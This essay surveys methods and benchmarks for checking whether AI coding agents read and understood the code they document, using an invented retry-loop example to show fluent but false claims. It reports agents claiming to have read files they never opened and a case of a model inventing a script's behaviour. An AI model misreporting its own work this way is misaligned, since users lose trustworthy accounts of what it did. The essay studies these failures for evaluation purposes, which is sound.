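# Checking That an AI Agent Has Read and Understood the Code It Documents

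## Reading, using and understanding code: the terms and an example

Software documentation is prose that explains what a program does, how its parts fit together, and what happens when something fails. People read it so that they don't have to read the code. AI systems now write a good deal of it. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) examined 33,097 pull requests (proposed sets of changes to a software project) that AI coding systems had opened on public projects. Of these pull requests, 41.5% changed documentation and 9.6% changed nothing else. These percentages are rough because ten projects supplied almost half of the sample.

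A maintainer who receives twenty pages about a codebase from an AI system must decide whether colleagues can rely on them. The prose will be fluent whether or not the system looked at the code, and checking every sentence by hand would take much of the time the document was supposed to save. The maintainer therefore needs faster checks and needs to know what each one establishes.

An *agent* here is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model reads the result and continues. Each request is a *tool call*. *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three simple tools for answering questions about well-known Python projects: reading a file, listing a directory and searching the code. Many agents also have a shell, which can run any command, including the program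 they are documenting. The *context* is the text the model is given to produce its next output, made up of its instructions, the conversation so far and the tool results. What the model learned in training is not part of the context, but it also shapes the output.

A *repository* is the collection of files that makes up a software project, together with its history. A *commit* is one fixed version of a repository, identified by a hash (a string of letters and digits). The contents of line 40 of a file may differ between commits, so any statement about particular lines needs to name a commit. A *claim* is one statement in a document that can be true or false on its own when checked against the code. A sentence often contains several claims.

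### Opened, entered, used, understood

When people say that an agent "read the code", they may mean that it opened a file, that the text of the file entered its context, that it used the text in writing, or that it understood the text. In practice, one of these can happen without another, and the evidence for each is different.

**Opening a file** leaves a tool call in the log, but counts of files read that are based on logs can be too low or too high. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents with one rules file, counted how often Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened that file with a tool call. It did so in 23 of 60 steps in one arm of the experiment and 49 of 60 in another. The paper's author warns that this is not a read rate. The agent's software loads some files when a session starts, without any tool call, and Gao and Chen point out that such files show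 up in the log only if the agent later reads or edits them. For Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent, the log parser in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* marked the rules file as read in every step, including 36 steps in which no such file existed. One family of agents in Gao and Chen's sample worked with files through the shell, and their count of its interactions with documentation was zero until they extracted file paths from the text of the commands.

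**Text entering the context** is a stronger condition. Establishing it requires checking what the tools returned rather than what the agent reports, since agents sometimes claim to have read files they never opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts content as read when it enters the agent's context through a tool call, and does not count a filename or a command alone. It calls a file "touched" once a single line unique to that file has appeared in a tool result. This threshold is lenient, as in 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every assigned file, it read less than half of the lines.

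An agent that reads only part of the relevant code can introduce errors. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark that traces which code agents inspect while they fix bugs, describes an agent called Prometheus working on requests, a Python library for web requests. The agent retrieved two methods of a class but not its constructor, the code that runs when a program creates an object of that class. Its patch passed the constructor a kind of value that the constructor does not accept, and 26 tests failed. A log of filenames alone would not have shown the omission, because the agent had retrieved code from the right file.

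**Use** is harder, because no entry in a log corresponds to it. Text can sit in the context and make no difference to what the model writes. *ContextBench* approximates use by having each agent declare, before it submits a fix, which code it considers essential to that fix. Human experts had already marked the code that each task requires, the "gold" code. The benchmark then computes how much of the gold code that an agent saw at some point is missing from its final declaration:

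drop = 1 − |declared ∩ gold| / |seen ∩ gold|

The drop was 0.179 for GPT-5, 0.196 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.431 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.435 for Devstral 2. These models are from 2025, and the exact values may not hold for later ones. A larger problem is that "used" here means "declared by the agent", and an agent can list code that played no part in its answer and leave out code that did. Changing the code and checking whether the text changes with it would give stronger evidence. Gao and Chen faced a related limit and dropped the purpose of a read from their coding scheme, because tool-call logs do not contain it and any guess about it would be unfalsifiable.

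**Understanding** can be observed only through performance, and what should count as understanding is disputed. As a modest working definition, an agent understands code if it can state correctly what the code does in particular cases, including cases that the names and comments do not reveal. In experiments that give some idea of how understanding relates to reading, Smyth and colleagues hid known faults in sets of files, registered in advance every line a reader would need to spot each fault, and recorded whether all of those lines reached the agent's context. Agents reported a fault 83.2% of the time when they had read the evidence for it and 1.8% when they had not.

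So reading was nearly necessary in that setting, but about one time in six it was not enough. The models could find the faults, since the experimenters had checked beforehand that a model given only the relevant files reported every one. A missing report doesn't show whether the agent passed over the lines, misread them, or judged the fault too small to mention. A language model also decided whether each report had identified the fault, which adds some noise.

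### Proxy evidence

The four conditions don't strictly build on one another either. An agent can write a true claim about a file it never opened, because it remembers the project from training or because the obvious guess is right. Much of what reviewers look for in a document is therefore *proxy evidence*, which usually accompanies understanding but can occur without it. The standard example is a correct file path.

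Zhang and colleagues measured unusually directly how far that proxy can be trusted. They graded answers about code on accuracy, completeness and specificity, meaning reference to particular files, functions or classes. They scored specificity separately because they regard such references as "the primary evidence that an agent genuinely navigated the codebase". But they also put the questions to four models that had no access to any repository, and on a set of 100 questions those models still scored between 3.54 and 4.05 out of 5 for specificity. The same answers scored between 2.43 and 3.28 for accuracy, so they looked better grounded in the code than their accuracy justified.

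Zhang and colleagues found that every model scored at least 4.78 for specificity when it had a repository to read. The proxy is therefore somewhat informative, and a document that names no files should worry its reader. How reassuring a high score is depends on the project. The repositories in the experiment were famous Python libraries such as Django, whose layout the models had probably seen many times in training. I expect an unassisted model to do worse on a company's private code, but even there it could guess a common file name such as config.py, where many projects keep their settings, without reading the code.

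### The retry example

The following example is an invented job runner. It is short enough to remember in full and is spread over three files, as real code tends to be. It omits the import lines.

```python
# config.py
MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3

# retry.py
def backoff(attempt):
    return 5 * (attempt + 1)      # seconds

# worker.py
def run(job):
    for attempt in range(MAX_ATTEMPTS):
        try:
            return dispatch(job)
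        except TransientError:
            sleep(backoff(attempt))
    dead_letter.put(job)
```

The function `run` tries to carry out a job by calling `dispatch`. If the call succeeds, `run` returns the result and is finished. If the call fails with a `TransientError`, an error that may go away by itself (a dropped connection, say), `run` sleeps for a while and goes round the loop again. In Python, `range(3)` produces the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the loop runs at most three times. After that, `run` puts the job into a dead-letter store, a holding place for work that the system has given up on. For a job that hits a transient error every time, and fails instantly, the sequence looks like this:

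| Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | First attempt fails; `run` sleeps 5 seconds |
| 5 | Second attempt fails; `run` sleeps 10 seconds |
| 15 | Third attempt fails; `run` sleeps 15 seconds |
| 30 | The job goes into the dead-letter store; `run` ends without an error |

An agent documenting this code writes, "A failed job is retried three times with exponential backoff, then the last error is raised." The sentence reads well, but all four of its claims are wrong.

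The phrase "retried three times" is wrong because the job gets three attempts, and the first is not a retry, so there are only two retries. This mistake is common because the industry uses these terms inconsistently. AWS's *Retry behavior*, a guide to the client libraries for Amazon's cloud services, defines a maximum of 3 attempts as one initial request and up to two retries. In AWS's *Retries*, the guide for the Python library, `max_attempts = 3` produces three calls when set in a configuration file but four when set in a `Config` object in the code. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for agents built on small language models, includes a retry algorithm whose "max retries" parameter defaults to three, but the loop makes three calls, which means two retries. A name like `MAX_ATTEMPTS` suggests which number the author meant, but a reader has to check the loop to know how many calls the code makes.

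The phrase *with exponential backoff* is wrong for this code. Backoff means waiting longer after each failure, and it is exponential if each wait is a fixed multiple of the one before, typically double. Here each wait is five seconds longer than the last (5, 10, 15), so the growth is linear. Doubling would give 5, 10, 20. The first two waits are the same in both schedules and the third comes after the final attempt, so the times of the attempts alone would not show which schedule the code uses. The difference appears if somebody raises `MAX_ATTEMPTS` to 6. A job that keeps failing then reaches the dead-letter store after 105 seconds of waiting, while a reader of the document who assumed doubling would expect 315.

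*Then the last error is raised.* Raising an error in Python interrupts the calling code, which must handle the error or crash. After three transient errors, `run` stores the job and returns normally instead of raising the last error. An engineer who trusted the document might write code to catch the error and send an alert, but the alert would never go out, and failed jobs would accumulate in the store.

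The loop in `run` catches only `TransientError`. If `dispatch` raises any other error, for example because a job's data is malformed, `run` passes that error to its caller without retrying the job or sending it to the dead-letter store. `run` never passes on a `TransientError` from `dispatch`.

Each of these mistakes matches a common convention. Three, for example, is the default `maxRetries` setting in Spring AI, a widely used Java framework, according to *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026). Exponential backoff dates back to the design of Ethernet, and the big cloud providers recommend it. When the attempts run out, AWS's libraries return the error to the caller. The missing qualification about error types also has a precedent in ordinary technical writing. AWS's guide introduces the standard mode by saying that it "retries failed requests using exponential backoff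 with jitter" (jitter is a random variation in the wait), and only later lists the errors that this mode never retries.

The agent's sentence would be nearly right for some other programs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, describes a client that makes three attempts with randomised exponential waits, retries on any kind of error, and raises the error again if all three attempts fail. The sentence fits that client well, except that the agent confused attempts with retries. The agent gave a decent description of the usual retry loop, but the loop it was documenting works differently.

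Real code departs from the convention quite often, on the available evidence. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (Mehan and Saluja, 2026) examines 113 retry configurations from the production code of 23 open-source Python projects. In 31.0% of them the program retried without waiting, and only one randomised its waits, although the vendors advise it. Of the configurations that stated a retry count, the largest group (43.8%) set it above five. The sample is small and lopsided (one project supplied 23 of the configurations), so the percentages are weak evidence about software in general. They are still enough to show that assuming the usual behaviour is a poor basis for a claim about any particular repository.

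You can't tell from the sentence alone how the agent arrived at it. The agent may have opened none of the three files and described what job runners generally do. It may have opened only `worker.py`, seen a call to something named `backoff`, and written "exponential" from habit, though the line that stores the job would then have been in its context too. Or it may have had all three files in its context and written the familiar sentence anyway. If it had added "see `run` in `worker.py`", the reference would have been correct, but all four claims would still have been false.

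## How documentation agents work and how their output is usually graded

A large repository doesn't fit into a model's context. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) tests its documentation system on seven projects that range from 86,000 to 1.4 million lines of code. Systems like this therefore divide the repository into pieces, have a model describe each piece, and write the pages about the whole from the pages about the parts. The model may have written the overview page, which most people open first, with no code in its context.

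### From source files to pages

CodeWiki starts with a parser, a program that breaks code into its grammatical parts. The parser lists the functions, classes and modules in every file and records which of them call, import or inherit from which others. CodeWiki reduces all these links to a single relation, "depends on", and builds a *dependency graph* with one point for each piece of code and an arrow from each piece to the pieces it depends on. In the retry example, an arrow runs from `run` to `backoff`. Nothing in the three files depends on `run`, so CodeWiki would treat it as an entry point, a place where users or other programs start using the code.

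CodeWiki then divides the repository into a tree of modules. To keep the input small, this step uses only the components' identifiers, so the documentation's outline follows names and dependencies rather than what the functions do. Each module at the bottom of the tree gets its own agent, which writes a page and can read the module's full source and follow its dependencies into other modules. If a module is too large or too varied, its agent hands parts of it to other agents, up to three levels deep. Once the bottom modules have pages, a model writes the pages above them, ending with the overview.

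Two earlier systems, RepoAgent and DocAgent, don't write the higher-level pages. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes both as writing one text per function or class in dependency order, so that a function's text comes after the texts for the functions it calls. DocAgent divides the work among agents that read, search, write and verify. DeepWiki, a commercial service from Cognition, hosts AI-written wikis for open-source projects. Its pages refer to specific parts of the code, according to a user's post, *AI-generated OpenRefine documentation on DeepWiki*. Its pipeline isn't public, so outsiders can evaluate only the finished pages.

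Bae and colleagues' system, MemDocAgent, gives the whole repository to one agent and fixes the order of work in advance. The agent documents each function or class after everything it depends on, each directory after its contents, and the repository last. If functions call one another in a circle, the system treats the circle as a single unit when setting the order. The agent starts each unit with a fresh working context, but a store carries over that holds the finished documents, the claims in them, a score for each document and, for functions and classes, the source code.

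### Where a summary replaces the code

In CodeWiki, the model writes even the lowest-level parent pages without source code. It receives the child pages, the module tree, dependency information and some instructions. MemDocAgent's prompt for a function includes the function's source, but its prompt for a directory contains only a list of files. The agent's instructions describe the stored summaries as "the primary basis for module and repository-level documentation" and allow it to request code only to fill a specific gap. Bae and colleagues print parts of a run on PySnooper, a Python debugging tool, in which the agent wrote and revised the main module's page from stored documents without requesting any code.

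In the retry example, MemDocAgent would document `backoff` before `run`, with the line `return 5 * (attempt + 1)` in its context. Suppose it writes that the function "returns a delay that grows with each attempt", which is true but omits that the growth is linear. When the agent later documents the directory, it works from this summary and the one for `run`. It might then write "exponential backoff", the usual phrase for a delay that grows. This would be the first false statement, and the code that contradicts it would no longer be in the agent's context.

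The number of attempts could be lost even earlier, when the agent reads the code. The nodes in MemDocAgent's graph are functions, methods and classes, and the agent requests code from the repository by naming one of these. `MAX_ATTEMPTS = 3` is a bare assignment in a file that contains no functions. Based on the published description, the agent would see the name `MAX_ATTEMPTS` in the source of `run` but not its value, so it would have to guess that the value is three.

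MemDocAgent checks each draft before storing it. The agent grades its own draft from 0 to 1 for consistency with the code, completeness and helpfulness. A small separate model then compares the draft with the stored documents for the code's dependencies. The system counts a conflict when a claim mentions a dependency and no stored document supports the claim. The final score is the average of the agent's grade and the share of claims without conflicts, and a draft needs 0.9 to pass. After two failed revisions, the system stores the best draft anyway, which happened for 0.08% of components.

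The agent receives each conflict with an instruction to fix it by "aligning your documentation with the dependency's documented behavior". If the stored document is wrong and the new draft is right, following that instruction spreads the error. Bae and colleagues guard against this by using only documents that scored above 0.9 as references, but half of that score is the agent's rating of its own work. The check also flags statements because the stored page doesn't mention them. In the PySnooper run, it flagged the statement that the tool has no command-line commands because the stored page described tracing features and didn't mention commands. Of 29 drafts that never passed, Bae and colleagues judged 18 to be correct texts whose wording didn't match a neighbouring document's. The check therefore mainly makes the pages agree with each other. This is useful because contradictory pages can't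 both be right, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the pages share.

### Grading against another text

For many years researchers graded descriptions of code by *word overlap* with a human-written description. The best-known measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. Neither uses the code. If the reference is "The wait between attempts grows linearly," the false sentence "The wait between attempts grows exponentially" shares five of its six words, while the true sentence "Each pause is five seconds longer than the last" shares only "the".

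In *ReFEree*, which has the same first author as the MemDocAgent paper, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic scores track a summary's accuracy. They had ChatGPT write long summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions, with at least one deliberate error in each summary, and obtained labels from 1 to 5 for how well each summary matched the code. ROUGE and BLEU scores correlated only weakly with these labels. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, a common version of ROUGE reached 0.04 for Python and 0.17 for Java, while BLEU reached 0.02 and 0.07.

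Two good descriptions of one repository can differ in structure as well as wording, so Hoang and colleagues replaced the reference text with a checklist. They collect a project's official documentation and have three language models each turn it into a tree of weighted requirements, which they merge into one *rubric*. A requirement at the bottom of the tree for RAGFlow, one of their examples, reads "DeepDoc Visual Parser for complex layouts". Three *model judges*, language models that grade another model's output, then decide for each bottom requirement whether the generated documentation covers it adequately. The requirement's score is the share of judges who answer yes. Each higher item n takes the weighted average of the items c beneath it:

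S(n) = Σ w(c) · S(c) / Σ w(c)

CodeWiki averaged 68.79% over the seven projects and DeepWiki 64.06%, while two open-source alternatives scored 50.05% and 47.13%. CodeWiki beat DeepWiki on five projects and lost on the two written in C and C++.

The judges receive the generated documentation and the rubric, but not the code. If a rubric for the job runner contained "retries failed jobs with backoff", the false sentence from the retry example would satisfy it, and a correct sentence would score no higher. The score measures whether a document covers the same topics as the official documentation, and a model can know many of those topics without opening a file. Hoang and colleagues used versions of the projects from August and September 2025, later than the training data of the model that wrote the pages. This keeps recent changes out of the model's memory, but projects such as Electron and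 Logstash had published their documentation for years before then. The experiment did not include a run without the repository, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for their questions, so nobody knows how much of the 68.79% was available from memory.

Hoang and colleagues report that rubrics from different models were 73.65% similar in meaning and 70.84% similar in structure, and that the judges' verdicts varied little. These reliability figures measure agreement among models about a checklist that no one has thoroughly checked by hand. In a small blind trial, three people compared CodeWiki with DeepWiki on three projects and preferred CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons. If the two systems were equally good, CodeWiki would still win at least seven of the nine about 9% of the time. The trial also used only projects on which CodeWiki already had the higher score.

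User reports about DeepWiki suggest that documentation can have good coverage and still be inaccurate. In the Julia forum thread *AI-Generated Documentation(Deepwiki) + Julia*, a user who had generated pages for the package StreamSampling.jl found the general description acceptable but the details "really wrong". *Important Consideration*, a warning posted on the forum of the router operating system OpenWrt, relays reports of incorrect configuration options, command behaviour and architecture. These reports are anecdotal and partly second-hand, and they give no error rate.

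### Grading against the code

The truthfulness score in Bae and colleagues' evaluation of MemDocAgent is based on comparing the documentation with the source code. One model splits a document into single claims, leaving out headings, code blocks and diagrams. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives each claim with source code and labels it consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant. For a function's documentation, the second model receives the function and the components it depends on, and for a directory's, all the components inside. For the repository page, a program searches the claim for component and module names and fetches the matching files.

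The paper multiplies two quantities to get the score. With C, I and R as the numbers of consistent, inconsistent and irrelevant claims, they are

consistency = C / (C + I)

relevance = (C + I) / (C + I + R)

The product simplifies to C / (C + I + R), the share of all claims that the judge found consistent, so every claim counts equally. A page with the four false claims from the retry example and 36 correct remarks about file names and function signatures would score 0.90, even though those four might be the only claims an engineer needs.

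The same paper uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the *helpfulness* of each section from 1 to 5. One criterion, for instance, is whether a summary makes clear when and why to use a function. The paper does not list source code among the judge's inputs, and a fluent guess can meet such criteria well. A third score, *completeness*, checks for required headings and counts how many names from the code appear in the document, though a list of names would satisfy that count.

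Bae and colleagues ran the open-source systems on 20 Python repositories with two underlying models. In each pair below, the first figure is for Qwen3-Coder and the second for GPT-5-mini. DeepWiki uses its own model.

| System | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt per unit | 0.649 / 0.741 | 0.458 / 0.617 |
| RepoAgent | 0.835 / 0.850 | 0.391 / 0.449 |
| DocAgent | 0.800 / 0.831 | 0.556 / 0.671 |
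| CodeWiki | 0.772 / 0.653 | 0.628 / 0.708 |
| MemDocAgent | 0.916 / 0.952 | 0.690 / 0.800 |
| DeepWiki | 0.762 | 0.755 |

RepoAgent came second for truthfulness and last for helpfulness with both models. When CodeWiki switched from Qwen3-Coder to GPT-5-mini, the judge rated its pages more helpful, but they became less truthful. With GPT-5-mini, CodeWiki also scored well below DeepWiki for truthfulness, although it had scored higher than DeepWiki on CodeWiki's own benchmark. The two papers used different projects and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason not to treat a rubric score as a measure of accuracy.

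MemDocAgent's directory and repository pages, which are written from summaries instead of code, were somewhat less accurate than its function and class pages with both models tested. With Qwen3-Coder, truthfulness was 0.962 for functions and classes, 0.902 for directories and 0.883 for whole repositories. With GPT-5-mini, it was 0.974, 0.924 and 0.959. The cause is uncertain because the judge's evidence also changes from level to level.

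Code-based judging is much harder to pass with a guess, but it also has gaps. If a claim on the repository page names no component, such as "a failed job is retried three times", the program has nothing to look up. The judge is given only components, and a constant like `MAX_ATTEMPTS` isn't one, so the judge may lack the same line of code that the writer lacked. The score also excludes diagrams, although MemDocAgent is prompted to draw them for control flow and architecture.

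### Criteria from documentation standards

*Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes its criteria from published standards rather than from any one project. A model extracted candidate criteria from an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard for software documentation and from GitHub's style guide, and the researchers merged and reworded them by hand. The ISO list has 14 criteria and the GitHub list has 12, each scored from 1 to 5. They cover correctness and completeness, as well as readability, navigation, accessibility and internationalisation.

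CodeDoc scored 11.6% to 17.0% higher than RepoAgent on ten Python projects. The comparison favours CodeDoc because the grading criteria also appear in its writing prompt and guide one round of revision, while RepoAgent's prompts predate the criteria.

In the formal definition, each score depends on both the document and the repository. But a judge can assess readability or navigation from the text alone, and averaging dilutes the criteria that do need the code. If a document earns 1 instead of 5 on one of 14 criteria, its mean falls by only 0.29. A well-organised document that misdescribes what happens on failure could still score higher than a plain and accurate one.

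### Agreement between model judges and people

Han and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.72 between their model judge and human graders. That is fairly high, but it is for quality in general, and the judge's scores may match human scores more closely on clarity than on factual accuracy.

The summaries with deliberate errors test the narrower question. For Python, GPT-4.1-mini judges given a function and its summary reached correlations of about 0.40 with the labels. ReFEree, which Bae and colleagues propose in that paper, checks each sentence of a summary for four kinds of error and also gives the judge the code of directly related functions. Its correlation was 0.46 with the related code and 0.40 without it. So a judge needs the surrounding files for much the same reason a writer does.

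These figures may overstate how well the judges perform, because three language models proposed each label before people corrected it. But the scores also depend heavily on the model. One standard judging prompt scored 0.40 with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.15 with a small Llama model, and stronger recent models may well do better than either.

A simple check would miss many of the errors that matter. Before building its test set, ReFEree had three older models summarise 100 functions and marked every mistake by hand. Wrong names, which a program can catch by checking that a named function exists, made up 14% of the mistakes. Another 35% were wrong accounts of what the code does, and 33% were statements that the code gave no basis for.

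All of this evidence concerns single functions. MemDocAgent's truthfulness judge is partly based on ReFEree but uses a different model and different labels, and Bae and colleagues give no figure for its agreement with people. They did test the check inside the pipeline on 50 random documents that three of the paper's authors labelled as pass or fail, and it matched their verdict on 94%. About 97% of MemDocAgent's documents describe a single function, method or class, so a random sample of 50 would contain only one or two pages about a directory or a repository.

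## Writing about code from memory, names and old comments

A judge that compares a document with the code can find false claims, but it can't tell how the writer arrived at a true one. An agent can describe code it hasn't read by relying on its memory of the project from training, on names and the conventions they suggest, or on other people's comments and documentation. Because these sources are often right, it's hard to notice when an agent has relied on them. Memory is wrong when the project has changed since the model's training, names mislead when the code departs from convention, and comments mislead when a developer changes the code without updating them.

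### Projects that the model remembers

Most of the evidence about memory comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") on popular Python projects. Normally an agent receives an issue and the repository and has to write a fix. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of the file that needed changing. An answer counted if it exactly matched a file in the real fix. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked issues from 12 projects, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 named a correct file 76% of the time.

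Some issues reveal the answer because the person reporting the bug pasted in a file path or an import statement. o3 still scored 70% on the issues without such a hint. Good guessing could explain part of that score. An issue about scikit-learn's `RidgeClassifierCV` probably concerns a file about ridge regression, and a model can infer that without having seen the issue before.

To estimate how much of the score came from memory, Liang and colleagues tested models on other issues. In their chart, o3 drops to 59% on mostly newer issues from the same 12 projects and to 55% on issues from seven other popular Python projects. (Their text gives a maximum of 53% for the other projects, but the chart shows two models slightly above that.) The drop on newer issues suggests that models had memorised particular older ones, though the newer issues may also be harder. The remaining score could reflect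 memory of the projects' layout as well as guesswork, since the other projects had also been public for years.

Liang and colleagues ran two further tests for memorised code. In the first, they deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to restore them. Of the five-token sequences that Claude 4 Opus wrote, 34.9% matched the real code (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In the second, they gave models the lines just before a change, with no description of the bug, and asked them to continue. Depending on the model, the continuation exactly reproduced at least one changed passage in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks. These percentages probably overstate memorisation somewhat, because a one-line change can be easy to guess.

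Newer models show the same pattern. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal each issue to a model piece by piece, from the general to the specific, and look for details in its replies that the prompt hadn't yet contained. Each of the four models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, recalled such details for more than 65% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. That count includes replies that only named an affected file or function, which a model might guess. On more than 18% of the issues, the models recalled parts of the fix or its tests, which are much harder to guess. The agents also solved fewer issues after the researchers disguised the code's names and layout.

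Memory seems to matter less when an agent has the code in front of it. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of how credible bug-fixing benchmarks are, filtered SWE-bench Verified from 500 bugs to 174, and the success rate of one leading entry fell only from 78.8% to 74.7%. When models failed to repair bugs whose fixes they had seen before, the most common cause was not finding the faulty code (16 of 30 cases). Evidently, a model can't always recall code it saw in training when it needs to.

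A model that documents code from memory may also accurately describe a version that the reader isn't running. Its training data can contain several releases of a project, along with tutorials and forum answers about them, and what it remembers isn't tied to a particular commit.

### Guesses from names

A company's private code may not be in any training data, but an agent can find its file and function names almost immediately by listing directories and searching for function definitions. Zhang and colleagues, who created the benchmark Code-QA-Bench, give the example of `validate_email_format`, a name that conveys most of the function's purpose.

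In the retry example, a listing and a search would reveal `config.py`, `retry.py`, `worker.py`, `run` and `backoff`. An agent that knew only these names and how job runners generally behave could write the whole false sentence about three retries, exponential backoff and a raised error. The name `backoff` is accurate, since the waits do get longer, but it doesn't include the formula. Names seldom include units, limits or what happens on failure.

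*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a case in which a model invented what a script does. Sánchez was preparing a paper with Anthropic's Fable 5 in September 2026 when the model gave him accurate tables of results and a false description of `rebuild_paper1a_strong.py`, which it said generated the experiment's multi-step questions. He noticed inconsistencies, checked the source documents and challenged the model, which replied that it had made up the description: "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The case rests on his report alone, and only reviewers can obtain the transcript. The model's admission is also weak evidence of how the error arose, because it came after Sánchez objected and may be no more reliable than the original description.

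How convincing such guesses look is clearer from experiments on less famous projects. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-QA-Pro*, observed that on existing sets of questions about repositories, models often did nearly as well without the code as with it. They cite *SWE-QA* (2025), which has 720 questions about 15 Python repositories. For their own set they drafted questions about lesser-known projects and had three models answer each one without any repository. A model judge scored the answers against a reference. If s is a model's average score on question q, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that model's scores over all questions, then

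z(q) = (s(q) − μ) / σ

difficulty(q) = −(average of z(q) over the three models)

Standardising the scores this way keeps a model that scores high on everything from distorting the result. Lyu and colleagues discarded low-difficulty questions, which the models answered well without looking at the code, and kept 260 questions on 26 projects. They then tested various models with and without tools for exploring the code. Scores are out of 10, and the first figure in each pair is without tools.

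| Model | Correctness | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.34 / 7.34 | 8.65 / 8.88 | 8.12 / 9.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.42 / 6.86 | 9.02 / 8.89 | 9.23 / 9.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.19 / 6.94 | 8.83 / 8.78 | 8.83 / 8.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.34 / 2.84 | 8.68 / 8.09 | 8.47 / 7.18 |

Answers written without the code were mostly wrong, but the judge rated them about as relevant and clear as answers written with it. GPT-4.1's answers were rated slightly less clear when it had tools. A document's clarity and relevance are therefore almost no evidence that its author looked at the code.

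The correctness scores are low partly because the filter removed questions that models could guess, so they aren't an estimate of how often a guess about an ordinary project is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the three filtering models, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, which were not, scored about the same. Llama barely improved even with access to the repository, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to weak use of the tools.

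### Comments that have gone out of date

Suppose the `backoff` function in the retry example once doubled the wait each time. A developer later changed the formula and forgot the *docstring*, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function:

```python
def backoff(attempt):
    """Double the wait after each failure, starting at 5 seconds."""
    return 5 * (attempt + 1)
```

An agent that opens this file has both the docstring and the `return` line in its context. If it relies on the docstring, it will write "exponential backoff", which is wrong. A log would show that the file entered its context, and a citation to the function would point to the right place. To find the error, somebody has to compare the agent's sentence with the `return` line.

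The benchmarks discussed here do not show how often agents follow a stale comment that contradicts the code beneath it. The nearest is *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents fixing bugs can resist a plausible but wrong explanation in the issue text. Agents may treat a docstring differently from an issue, though, because an issue is somebody's account of a problem, while a docstring sits beside the code and appears to have the programmer's authority.

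### What access to the code adds

Zhang and colleagues designed Code-QA-Bench to measure the contributions of prior knowledge, code and documentation as differences between scores. They took ten well-known Python projects from SWE-bench and pinned each to one commit.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each answer before its question. It received a passage of a project's documentation as a topic, explored the source code, and wrote a reference ("gold") answer with at least three facts found there. The answer had to go beyond the passage, for instance into a function that the described code calls. One automatic check compared the answer with the passage, and another removed or rewrote claims that the code alone could not support. The model then turned the answer into a short question and a list of points to cover. For example, one question is how pytest, a testing tool, combines several errors from cleaning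 up after a test.

This process produced 528 *code-derivable* questions. For another 100 questions, which they call *doc-dependent*, the model wrote the gold answers from documentation alone.

Four models answered the questions under three conditions. They had no repository in the first, a copy without docstrings, comments or documentation files in the second (code-only), and the full repository in the third. A parser located the docstrings and a similar tool located the comments, so removing them left the executable code intact. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the score is the total divided by 15. The results on the code-derivable questions were as follows.

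| Model | No repository | Code only | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.891 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.442 | 0.892 | 0.899 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.514 | 0.873 | 0.882 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.482 | 0.772 | 0.755 |
| Mean | 0.500 | 0.857 | 0.864 |

Access to the code raised the mean from 0.500 to 0.857, a gain of 0.357 (second column minus first). Documentation added less than 0.01 (third minus second), as expected, because the researchers had removed anything that needed documentation from the gold answers. On the 100 doc-dependent questions, the means were 0.629, 0.860 and 0.931, so code added 0.231 and documentation a further 0.071. The paper's headline gain of 0.23 comes from these doc-dependent questions and understates how much access to the code helped on questions about the code.

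The documentation gain shows that agents use documentation when a question requires it. Presumably they would also use documentation that is wrong, such as a stale comment.

Subtracting the score without the repository from the score with it separates prior knowledge from reading only on average. A score of 0.500 without the repository reflects memory, guesses from convention, and hints in the question, which often names a function. The gain of 0.357 may understate how much of the answer came from reading, because an agent with the repository may look up a fact that it could have recalled. Claude and DeepSeek scored practically the same with the code, although Claude scored 0.118 higher without it, and their finished answers wouldn't necessarily reveal that difference.

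The models did better from memory on doc-dependent questions than on code-derivable ones. Among the code-derivable questions, they did best on "why" questions (0.536, against 0.479 to 0.500 for the other types). So a paragraph about why a module exists is weaker evidence that an agent has read the code than one about what the module does on the third failure.

References to particular files and functions are already a doubtful sign of reading, and once a model has the repository they don't show how good its answers are, because specificity scores are then all close to the maximum. On the doc-dependent questions, Gemini's accuracy rose from 4.13 to 4.58 when it gained access to documentation, while its specificity fell slightly, from 4.82 to 4.78. Specificity doesn't explain the gain from code, though. When only accuracy and completeness are counted, the mean doc-dependent score drops from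 0.63 to 0.57 without a repository and from 0.86 to 0.80 with code only, so the gap stays at 0.23.

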